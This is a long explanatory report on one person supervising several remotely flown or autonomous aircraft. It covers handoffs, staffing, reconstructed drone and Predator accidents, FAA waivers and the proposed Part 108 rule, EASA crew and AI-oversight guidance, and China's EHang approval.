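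SAFELAND, the European project on incapacitated pilots, did the reverse. Its ground operator handed the airliner in trouble to a stand-by operator and kept the four healthy flights. This gives the emergency one person's full attention and requires only one transfer. But the stand-by operator did not see the problem begin and needs time to learn what has happened. The choice depends partly on how many aircraft the supervisor is watching. If a supervisor with ten aircraft needs 20 seconds to hand off each of the nine healthy ones, the transfers take three minutes. A single command that transfers the whole group would make the pilots' preference practical, although the colleagues who receive the aircraft would still have to learn about them.

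The experts also suggested handing over a task instead of an aircraft. A colleague could take over the radio for a while, letting the first supervisor keep the aircraft and their knowledge of it. This avoids a full handoff but brings back some of the coordination problems that airline crews had when NASA put the two pilots in separate rooms.

They could not agree on when legal responsibility should move from one supervisor to the other. The timing may seldom matter in a planned handoff, but in an emergency an aircraft could crash after one supervisor has stopped watching it and before the other understands its situation.

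### What a team gains and what it costs

If supervisors share their aircraft as a team, it is much less likely that all of them will be busy when an aircraft needs help. Suppose two supervisors have ten aircraft each, and each aircraft independently needs help 1% of the time. If they work separately, the supervisor will already be busy in about 9% of the cases where an aircraft needs help. If either can help any of the twenty aircraft, both will be busy in only about 1.5% of cases. With four supervisors sharing forty aircraft, all four will be busy in less than 0.1% of cases.

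These figures are the best case because they assume that whoever is free can help at once, even with an aircraft they have not been watching. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to catch up may help no sooner than one who must first finish with another aircraft. The arrangement therefore depends on displays that let people join a flight quickly. NASA's work with airliners suggests that such displays can succeed when a pilot is on board. The team must also keep two people from taking the same problem while another goes unattended.

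Researchers know little about how much work this coordination adds. In *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) wrote that how to divide the work among people who fly several remotely piloted aircraft was "still unknown". A later desktop simulation, *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025), examines how the complexity of the work grows when several operators have to coordinate several aircraft, starting from a load of two. That is a better question than how many aircraft one person can watch, because a second operator can share the work but also has to be kept informed.

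A team also needs spare capacity, which reduces the saving. For example, four supervisors might each be able to manage at most ten aircraft. If each normally has ten and one has an emergency, that person's other nine aircraft have to go to three colleagues who are already at their limit. To leave room for a handover, each supervisor could normally have only seven, so the company would have to staff for seven aircraft per person even if it advertised a limit of ten.

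The alternative is to keep someone on standby. NASA's experts gave this idea little support because it would make poor use of staff, and they had similar doubts about having two supervisors watch the same aircraft around each handoff. Their objection is stronger for delivery companies, which have little money to spend on each flight, than for air taxi companies, which could pay for relief staff and still save a lot on labour with three aircraft per supervisor.

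Neither spare capacity nor a standby supervisor is enough when the same storm reaches every aircraft the team has. Sharing works because someone is usually free when another supervisor needs help, but a storm that affects every aircraft makes them all busy at once. A company could assign some of its supervisors to aircraft in another city, so that they are likely to be free when a storm hits the first city. However, they would know less about the local airspace, and the experts wanted to seat regional teams together to protect that knowledge.

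## What accidents and daily operations show

Most of the evidence on takeover times and fleet sizes comes from simulators, but investigators have also reconstructed several real emergencies in remotely flown aircraft, some of them second by second. In the older cases, the remote pilot was responsible for only one aircraft, so those cases show how much of the difficulty comes from being on the ground.

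### Over before anyone could act

In September 2013 a power converter failed on a US Air Force Predator that had just finished a 20-hour surveillance mission, as its controllers were preparing to hand it to the landing crew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft sent engine, electrical and flight-control warnings, and two seconds later the controllers lost contact. The Predator spiralled into the Mediterranean.

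Two seconds is less than half the time NASA's remote pilots took just to react to a traffic alert. The fault that caused the emergency apparently also cut the link.

Joby lost a prototype air taxi almost as quickly in February 2022, near Jolon, California. Nobody was on board. The remote pilot had nearly 3,000 hours of flying experience and was flying only this aircraft, and a second aircraft followed to observe. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a deliberate dive to 181 knots, faster than the aircraft would fly in service. At about 8,900 feet, much higher than most air taxis will fly, a blade broke off one of the six propellers and hit the propeller next to it. Three more blades came off the first propeller within a couple of seconds. The remote pilot lost control, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed half a mile away.

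The aircraft was breaking up, so neither a remote pilot nor a pilot on board could have done much after the first blade came off. An aircraft that could still glide would have had several minutes from that height. Vibration grew rapidly just before the failure, and software that slowed the aircraft at the first sign of it might have helped, if there was enough warning. The better opportunity to prevent the accident came before take-off. Data from earlier flights showed that the tilting mechanism of the propeller that failed behaved differently from its mirror image on the other wing, but Joby's engineers had not predicted that the difference would matter in this way.

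Because Joby was testing the aircraft beyond its normal limits, the crash is no guide to how often air taxis will fail in service.

### Seventeen minutes over Arizona

The remote pilot of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 had much more time but did not understand what was wrong. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot.

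The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel valve when used for flying and the opening of the lens when used for the camera. The camera operator's lever usually sat in the middle. If control of the aircraft moved to the second console with the lever still in that position, the fuel valve closed.

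According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the first console froze about half an hour after the pilot had come back on duty at three in the morning. He moved to the second console and transferred control to it. He later told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which called for matching the levers before the transfer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console, with its lever set to cut off the fuel |
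| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a lower screen |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all remaining data and video |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console did not normally show engine data on its main display, because a camera operator does not need it. He phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar nearby. He and a technician mistakenly came to believe that the second console had frozen too.

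They then switched off the ground transmitter so the aircraft would begin its lost-link plan and climb to a safe height. But the plan required a working engine. To save its battery, the aircraft had shut down its backup satellite link, and its automatic ignition could not work without that link. The aircraft kept gliding until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal.

The instructor walked in and soon saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then nobody could contact the aircraft. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

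A different action would probably have saved the aircraft. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes between the engine warning and the loss of data, roughly three times the 40 seconds estimated earlier for an unfamiliar failure. To fix the problem, he first had to move one lever forward. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way and restarted it.

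The Nogales accident supports the unions' argument about missing cues, since a pilot on board would have heard the engine stop. But the remote pilot had only 27 hours on the aircraft type and was not supposed to fly it unless an instructor was in the room. The consoles had frozen 16 times in less than five months without anyone finding the cause. Better management could have corrected these training and equipment problems without putting a pilot on board.

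The accident also shows how a lost-link plan can fail when the aircraft is in trouble. Controllers expected the Predator to follow its usual route at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down through airspace open to other aircraft. It had shut off its transponder to save power, so the controllers could not see its altitude. Tucson's controllers cleared the airspace below 15,000 feet at 03:52, about two minutes after the crash. Neither the pilot nor air traffic control had declared an emergency.

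The NTSB asked for a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, using either onboard software or a backup satellite connection. Onboard software would have been more dependable, because the pilot could have sent a satellite command only after working out that the engine had stopped.

### The wrong switch

Another Predator crashed in August 2006, during training at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, the pilot meant to raise the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The crash caused about $1.4 million in damage and injured no one.

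This pilot knew what he wanted the aircraft to do, so better situation awareness would not have prevented the mistake. Pilots normally raise the landing gear soon after take-off, when they have little height in which to restart an engine. Changing the controls would have been more useful, for example by making it harder to shut down the engine in flight.

Supervisors at Wing and Wisk have no manual controls, so they cannot make this mistake, but they could still send a sensible command to the wrong aircraft.

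### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews had scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops at about 06:58 and found none. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday.

The first drone set off at 09:47:24 on a route about 200 feet above the ground. Its data ended 99 seconds later, just short of the crane, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's investigations. It crashed about 1.25 miles from the launch site, so it had averaged at least 45 miles an hour. At that speed, a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to take over would have to know about the crane while the drone was still 1,000 feet away. The drone would have had to detect the crane from that distance and raise an alert,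 or avoid it without help.

The second collision was much easier to prevent, because the second drone took off at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first hit the crane. A supervisor who knew about the first collision could have kept the second drone on the ground with one command. The crane operator had felt the impact and stopped work, but he was still examining the damage when the second drone arrived.

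The investigators' account does not mention the remote pilot, so it is unclear whether anyone at Amazon knew what had happened to the first drone. The drone was on the ground with its battery on fire, so it would not have been sending normal progress reports, and the station had probably lost contact with it. If so, there was a reason to hold the next flight on that route even before anyone knew about the crane.

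The two drones shared a route and a hazard, but the system did not take the first drone's loss into account when handling the second flight. When a drone disappears, the company's software could hold every launch along the same route until someone has checked, without waiting for a supervisor to order it. Brief link failures would sometimes cause needless delays, but a late delivery does much less harm than a second crash. This safeguard does not have to be on the aircraft, so the third view's emphasis on onboard automation leaves out part of the solution.

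The second drone fell from about 200 feet to about 60 feet in roughly four seconds after striking the crane, according to the flight data in NTSB Reports. That is close to the earlier estimate for a drone that has lost its lift.

Amazon planned to resume drone deliveries near Phoenix two days later (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes*, 2025).

### Software that fails and software that limits the damage

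In June 2023, a delivery drone in Balbriggan, near Dublin, was descending to lower its package when it hit a building. Its control system responded to the impact by starting a flight-termination procedure, which released a parachute. The drone came down in a clear area beside the building, badly damaged, and nobody reported an injury. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit published its *Final Report* (2026) almost three years later.

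The drone hit a building during an automated flight, but a second automatic system limited the harm by releasing a parachute. A supervisor might have prevented the collision by noticing that the drone was too close to the building, but could not have released the parachute quickly enough afterwards. The clear landing area was fortunate, since a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind.

Amazon has a less drastic response, which it calls a safe contingent landing. One of its drones used it in Waco, Texas, after clipping an internet cable while climbing, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The drone landed safely without a parachute. Thin cables are hard to detect, and a supervisor without a close live picture would probably not see one either.

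A test in Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025 shows why such landings are hard to design. Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the one they were testing, so moving away from one hazard could have brought the tested drone closer to the other. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the outcome as a collision, with substantial damage to the drone.

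*Flying* magazine reports that earlier failures in testing, some of them related to altitude sensors, led Amazon to pause its public drone deliveries.

### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force tried one-to-many control long before delivery companies did. In September 2005, it had one pilot control two Predators, then four, over southern Nevada. In the Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, a test commander said the pilots were impressed with the system, including the situation awareness it gave them.

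The control system that let one pilot fly four Predators entered operational use in March 2006, and the Air Force used it to support the war in Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) explains that the pilot could actively engage one target while the other three aircraft stayed near fixed targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight, a smaller saving than the ratio of one pilot to four aircraft suggests.

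The arrangement worked only while three of the aircraft had little to do. If a second target started to move, the pilot had two demanding jobs at once.

By May 2009 the Air Force was back to one crew for each Predator. Its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and said he wanted each crew to fly several, according to an Air Force Times report relayed by SatNews (2009). He did not explain why the earlier system had fallen out of use. The Air Force had tripled its Predator and Reaper patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan in two years, from 11 to 33, so it had good reason to keep a system that needed fewer pilots if it worked well. A shortage of suitable ground stations could also explain the return to single control.

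A later study, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), suggests what difficulties the pilots may have faced. It modelled the workload of one pilot controlling several Predators. Conflicts between tasks increased quickly from three aircraft upwards. With four, the modelled pilot was overloaded 21% of the time in calm conditions, and the workload became unmanageable when targets or plans changed. Much of the workload came from communication, as NASA's group later found for civilian operations.

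This was a computer model, and the models that predicted overload for Wing's pilots were too pessimistic. But a Predator pilot had far more to do than a delivery drone pilot does. The Predator did not have automatic landing in 2009, and a former Pentagon official blamed the lack of it for crashes caused by human error. Schwartz replied that the Air Force had given priority to better sensors because troops on the ground needed them.

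The Air Force increased the number of aircraft per pilot before it automated the most demanding parts of the flying. Wisk and Wing are automating those parts first. The trial is therefore a warning to companies whose supervisors still have to steer or negotiate each flight, but it is much less relevant to drones that fly and land by themselves.

### Ten drones over Dallas

Trevor Wischnewsky supervises up to ten drones at once for Flytrex, which delivers food and other goods around Dallas. He monitors them from an operations centre, using data from satellite navigation, lasers and other sensors, and doesn't normally fly them himself. MIT Technology Review profiled him in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article.

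Wischnewsky recalled one flight on which the wind suddenly picked up seconds after a drone had taken off. He noticed the change, judged that the flight should not continue and told the drone to return, and it came back safely. He had time to act because the drone, although close to the ground, could still fly. Supporters of remote supervision say a person can give this kind of help, and it worked here in a real operation with a supervisor responsible for several aircraft.

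But it is hard to say how much the intervention achieved. Without it, the drone might have completed the delivery, turned back by itself or crashed. Auto GCAS, the F-16's recovery system, waits until a crash is almost certain. A careful supervisor intervenes earlier, which makes it harder to prove that any one intervention prevented an accident.

Flytrex also requires more of its supervisors than Wing does. They need an FAA drone pilot's certificate and a training course of several weeks, partly so that they can take over a drone if necessary. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allows Flytrex's pilots to operate more than one drone at a time.

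An automated traffic-management network helps supervisors keep different companies' drones apart. Flytrex, Wing and others use it to exchange flight information. In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing flew in the same airspace at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, often for more than ten hours a day. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the network resolved every potential conflict automatically and that there were no airspace incidents. The companies' combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February.

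This is good evidence that software can take over a job that would otherwise grow with the number of drones. But it covers only drones that share their plans, and the operator of a crane or helicopter may not share theirs. The number of flights also limits the evidence. If the network had handled 3,000 overlapping flights without an incident, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an incident rate above about one in 1,000. Amazon has set a goal of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that scale, even one accident per million deliveries would mean about 500 accidents a year.

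### Counting the rescues

A fair comparison would need the number of supervised flights, how often supervisors stepped in, and how many of those interventions prevented a bad outcome. Wischnewsky's story is one successful intervention with no total for comparison, and the Dallas figures cover conflicts resolved by software rather than human interventions. An intervention rate would also be hard to interpret, because a supervisor who steps in once every 1,000 flights may have excellent drones or may be missing problems that a more attentive person would catch.

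Accidents are better documented than rescues, but unevenly. The NTSB reconstructed the Nogales crash from recorded data and interviews with the people in the ground station. Its account of the Tolleson collisions covers the drones and the crane in detail but leaves out the supervisor. It did not investigate the Waco incident, which is understandable when a small drone hurts nobody. As a result, the least may be known about what supervisors saw and did in the accidents most relevant to one-to-many supervision.

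The delivery drones carried no people, so their record is a poor guide to air taxis. A two-seat aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang may be a closer comparison. It has no pilot on board, and China's aviation regulator certified it in 2023. But a total of safe EHang flights would help settle the dispute over one-to-many supervision only if it came with figures for how many aircraft each ground operator was supervising, how many flights carried passengers and how often someone had to intervene.

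## What regulators allow and what they demand

Regulators have had to write rules without those figures, relying in some on a person to rescue an aircraft in trouble and in others on the aircraft itself.

### One drone per pilot, unless the FAA agrees to more

Part 107, the main US rule for small drones, allows a person to pilot only one at a time (section 107.35). Someone must also normally keep the drone in sight. A person without a certificate may fly only if a certificated pilot supervises them and can "immediately take direct control", according to the text published by Rupprecht Law. The rule therefore relies on a person who is following one drone and can fly it by hand.

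A company can ask the FAA to waive the one-drone limit if it can show that its flights would still be safe. The waiver that allowed Wing 50 drones per pilot lasted three months and expired at the end of August 2025. A broader one took effect two days later and allows up to 100. The FAA gave Zipline a more restrictive waiver that November.

| Condition | Wing | Zipline |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per pilot | Up to 100 | Up to 10 |
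| Expires | September 2029 | July 2027 |
| Maximum height above the ground | 400 feet | 699 feet at one site, 2,600 feet at another |
| Where the pilot must be | In the continental United States | Inside the area of operation |
| People underneath | Allowed, but no crowds and no lingering overhead | Only people taking part |
| Carrying other people's goods for pay | Not beyond the pilot's sight | Not allowed |

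Paid deliveries fly under separate approvals, so the figure of 100 does not mean that the FAA has accepted that ratio for Wing's everyday business.

Most of the conditions on emergencies concern equipment. In both waivers, each drone needs an independent flight termination system that allows "a safe maneuver for recovery" if the command-and-control system fails. Before every flight, the pilot must make sure that this system and the geofence work. The ground station must be set up for automatic emergency actions, such as returning home or holding position. A drone that loses its link must follow a preset route to regain it, then a lost-link procedure. A failure on one drone must not affect the others.

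The waivers also require observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone and warn the pilot early enough to give way to other aircraft. A helicopter flying at 120 miles an hour covers two miles in one minute, so a pilot who needs 15 seconds to respond has time to spare if the observer spots the helicopter promptly. The same provision requires that the pilot have "sufficient time" to react to a mechanical failure, but does not specify how many seconds. An observer cannot give the pilot enough time if a drone loses all lift at 400 feet.

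Pilots must train in abnormal procedures, traffic avoidance and crew coordination, and must demonstrate their skills on the ground and in flight. The required topics do not include handling two emergencies at once. The FAA requires Wing to use the crew described in its application, "in the number and crew specialties as specified", but the waiver does not state that number. Counting observers and other staff, Wing would have fewer than 100 drones per person.

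### A coordinator instead of a pilot

Waivers cover one company at a time. In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed a general rule, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would apply to flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load. That is 24 times the weight limit in Zipline's waiver, so experience with small delivery drones is of little use for estimating the damage that the heaviest drones allowed under the rule could do.

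The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, which covers flights beyond visual line of sight, describes two jobs at companies that need a full operating certificate. Flight coordinators are the remote supervisors, who oversee the drones directly and intervene "if necessary". The operations supervisor is more like a manager, responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate.

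Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command, but the operations supervisor has final authority over the safety of all the drones without dealing with them directly. This partly answers who is responsible when an aircraft can act alone, by moving responsibility from the individual pilot to the company and its managers, who choose the software and decide how many drones each coordinator watches.

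Coordinators would have simplified controls and would not steer the aircraft. In a passage that DroneXL quotes, the FAA explains that it would rely on technology instead partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could keep the flight safe from on board. Pilots' unions conclude from the same fact that the person on the ground needs to be better qualified.

### How many drones per coordinator

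The FAA's proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) summarises section 108.210(b) as forbidding a company to assign a coordinator more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve plans to fly several drones. A delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 active drones across all its coordinators.

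The words "and emergency" matter because Wing's pilots coped with an average of 90 simulated drones in an hour, none of which had a fault. The permitted number would depend on which emergencies the FAA asks about. A company with good automation could justify a large number if the FAA asks about one failed drone. For a network failure that affects twenty drones at once, the company would have to show that each drone can stay safe for the several minutes it may take the pilot to get to it.

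This approach fits the experience of NASA's working group, which gave up looking for one ideal ratio. It also rewards companies for automation that reduces how often a drone needs help. But a fixed limit is easier to enforce, because an inspector can count the drones on a coordinator's screen but needs test results to know whether the coordinator could manage them in an emergency.

Part 108 could supply some of the missing evidence. Companies would have to report flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any operation that causes more than $500 in damage. They would also record which staff were assigned to each flight. With those records, the FAA could compare accident rates at different ratios. But the fact sheet's list of reports does not include successful interventions by coordinators, so the FAA still might not learn how often a person prevented an accident.

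### Objections from the drone industry

*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by AUVSI, the main US drone industry association, welcomes the proposal as a replacement for a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". But companies disagree about removing the pilot. The delivery company DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" it and considers "flight coordinator" too vague a title for a safety job. At a minimum, it wants coordinators to have training like that of the control-centre specialists who support air ambulance helicopters.

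The knowledge of weather and airspace that comes with a pilot's certificate could help a coordinator decide when to stop launching, or where to send a drone that can stay in the air. It would not help anyone recover a falling drone in four seconds. The existing certificate for small drones requires a written test but no flying test, so it is weak evidence that someone can manage an emergency. A simulator exercise in which several drones fail at once would test the relevant skills more directly.

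*A Global Patchwork*, by Ley and Carnaroli, finds that aviation authorities worldwide have paid much less formal attention to the people who operate drones than to the aircraft and the airspace. It reports that the FAA in the United States mostly relies on the general "fit for flight" standard that it also applies to pilots of crewed aircraft. That standard can keep a sick or exhausted person from flying, but it doesn't limit how many alerts a healthy operator has to answer.

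Companies that fly by hand have a different complaint. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Part 108 would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and that industry groups see no clear path for companies that already hold a waiver. Wing's waiver runs until 2029, but Nilsson says existing approvals would last only for a transition period that the FAA chooses. A counterproposal published by DroneXL would keep most of Part 108 and add a category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot always controls the aircraft, by hand or with a simple programmed route.

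The counterproposal would give police and survey crews the manual control they want without changing the rules for automated fleets.

### Who gives way

Pilots' groups have focused on collisions. Under the proposal, drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some airspace a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to the drone. The exceptions Ryan lists include aircraft using airports and heliports, the controlled airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

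In those encounters, the proposal relies on the pilot of the other aircraft, rather than the drone or its coordinator, to prevent a collision. That pilot may be unable to see a small drone in time. A pilot flying at 100 miles an hour who first sees a drone a quarter of a mile ahead has nine seconds to avoid it, even if the drone is hovering.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. In *Part 108*, the helicopter industry association VAI also objects to the right-of-way rules and the provisions on low-altitude flight. DroneUp also opposes giving drones priority, but would require all crewed aircraft to carry equipment that makes them electronically visible. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) recommends such equipment for every aircraft, using small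 portable devices where possible.

AOPA's solution puts the cost on drone companies, and DroneUp's puts it on aircraft owners. If the detection equipment works, AOPA's would protect pilots better, because a portable transmitter can run out of battery or be left at home. But broadcasting is a mature technology, and a small drone has little room for radar or cameras that can detect a non-broadcasting helicopter in time.

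The FAA asked for more comments on this dispute in January 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. Until the FAA publishes the rule, the parts about coordinators and right of way could change, and companies have to keep using waivers and exemptions.

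### Passengers without a pilot on board

Part 108 would not let drones carry people, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. An air taxi like Wisk's therefore needs a certificate for its design, and its operator needs permission to carry passengers. In 2024 the FAA and the European Union adopted operating rules for air taxis, but wrote them for aircraft with a pilot on board. EU law places uncrewed aircraft designed to carry people in the "certified" category, the strictest of three for drones. The aircraft needs a certificate, its operator needs approval and the remote pilot may need a licence.

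The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires air taxis that carry paying passengers to be able to continue flying and land safely after a critical failure in the propulsion system. A failure that would cause a catastrophe must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. EASA developed this design standard for air taxis with pilots, but it would have little reason to accept a lower one for air taxis without them.

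A company could hardly meet that target by relying on a supervisor's quick reaction. Suppose a certain failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and kills everyone on board unless the supervisor responds in time. To keep catastrophes to one in a billion flight hours, the supervisor could fail only once in 10,000 attempts. In NASA's traffic experiment, remote pilots responded late once in 265 conflicts, even with the slowest pilot excluded. At that rate, the catastrophe would occur almost 40 times as often as the target allows.

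Certification engineers do not usually calculate the probability that a crew will make an error, because they have no reliable way to do so. They may instead assume that the crew will respond correctly if the failure is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding. Regulators therefore have to decide when they can assume the same of a supervisor on the ground. The assumption is reasonable when an air taxi needs a new landing site and can hold its position for two minutes, but not when the aircraft is falling or the supervisor may be dealing with another flight.

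Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise and counter mistaken nose-down commands from the aircraft's software. In 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple simultaneous alerts and warnings could affect the pilots' response. A supervisor with several aircraft could face even more alerts, from unrelated flights.

### Europe's decision on smaller airline crews

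US and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum crew operations. A study EASA published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having both pilots at the controls.

The study identified several problems. The pilot at the controls might collapse or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot woken in an emergency can be groggy for some time. Going to the toilet is also difficult when nobody else is at the controls. EASA turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could make flights with two pilots safer before anyone reconsiders a smaller crew.

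This is a victory for the pilots' unions, because the arrangement EASA rejected was cautious. The second pilot would still have been on the aircraft and could have returned to the cockpit, so the arrangement did not depend on a data link. An airline that replaced that pilot with someone on the ground would have to solve the same problems and also show that the link was dependable.

The finding is less relevant to aircraft that can already fly and land without a pilot. EASA assessed cockpits designed for two pilots, who are an essential part of the safety system. It did not find that an aircraft designed from the start to need no pilot would be unsafe.

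### Human oversight of AI

EASA sorts AI in aviation into three levels. AI assists a person at level 1, works with a person as a team at level 2, and can act with little or no supervision at level 3. In November 2025 the agency published draft guidance on making AI trustworthy, which builds on earlier guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. The draft is meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

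A program that suggests three landing sites to a supervisor fits into level 1. Software that diverts an air taxi while the supervisor watches belongs in level 2 if the supervisor can realistically stop it. But if the software has to act within four seconds, the supervisor can override it only in theory, and it would be misleading to call this teamwork because the aircraft is acting alone. A regulator would do better to treat that function as level 3 and ask for stronger proof that it works.

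The guidance covers machine learning, which much onboard contingency automation does not need. A system that follows fixed rules, such as Auto GCAS, can go through the established process for certifying aircraft software. A company might therefore avoid the hardest certification problem by using machine learning to advise its supervisors and simpler software to respond to emergencies.

### International standards and China's exception

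ICAO's new standards for remotely piloted aircraft, due in late 2026 but possibly delayed until 2028, assume that each flight has a remote pilot in charge. They mainly cover aircraft that cross borders in the same airspace as airliners. ICAO's earlier manual on the subject excludes autonomous aircraft, which it defines as aircraft that do not allow a pilot to intervene in the flight. It also excludes ground stations that manage more than one aircraft at a time.

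Under ICAO's approach, a company that wants one operator to supervise several aircraft across borders would therefore need the agreement of each country on the route. This requirement would affect cargo airlines with international routes, but not air taxis flying 40 miles within one country.

China's aviation regulator has gone furthest in relying on the aircraft. It certified EHang's two-seat EH216-S in October 2023, after writing special conditions for the design because its existing standards did not fit. In March 2025 it gave two companies certificates to carry paying passengers, initially for sightseeing.

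The EH216-S follows preset routes while staff monitor it from a command centre, and the passengers have no flight controls. It has sixteen propellers, so fifteen remain if one fails. But short sightseeing trips on fixed routes are much easier to run than a city-wide taxi service in traffic.

China's decision shows that a regulator can allow an aircraft to carry passengers without a pilot on board. The FAA and EASA might not accept the same evidence, and the decision does not establish that one person can safely supervise a fleet of these aircraft.

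### Person or aircraft

The table compares what each regulator relies on when something fails suddenly and there are only seconds to respond.

| Rule or decision | Who or what must respond first | What the person is for |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | The pilot | Keeping one drone in sight and flying it |
| Waivers for Wing and Zipline | Mostly the drone | Avoiding traffic and stopping flights |
| Proposed Part 108 | The drone | Intervening if necessary |
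| EASA's finding on airliners | The two pilots | Flying, and checking each other |
| EASA's guidance on AI | Depends on the level of AI | Overseeing the AI and overriding it |
| ICAO's standards | The remote pilot, or the aircraft if the link fails | Taking charge of the flight |
| China's approval of EHang | The aircraft | Monitoring from the ground |

Whether regulators rely on a person or on the aircraft depends more on the aircraft's design than on whether it carries passengers. They rely on a person where the aircraft needs someone to fly it, and on the aircraft where its maker has designed it to fly alone. For example, they rely on EHang's aircraft to fly itself even though it carries passengers, but they rely on the pilot of a small drone under Part 107, which carries nobody.

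The rules are much less clear about emergencies that leave a supervisor between ten seconds and a minute to act, when the number of aircraft per supervisor matters most. The waivers require "sufficient time", and under Part 108 the test would be whether a coordinator can manage an emergency safely. A regulator could make either test much stricter by naming the emergencies, setting a deadline for each one, and requiring the company to show how often its slowest supervisors miss it.
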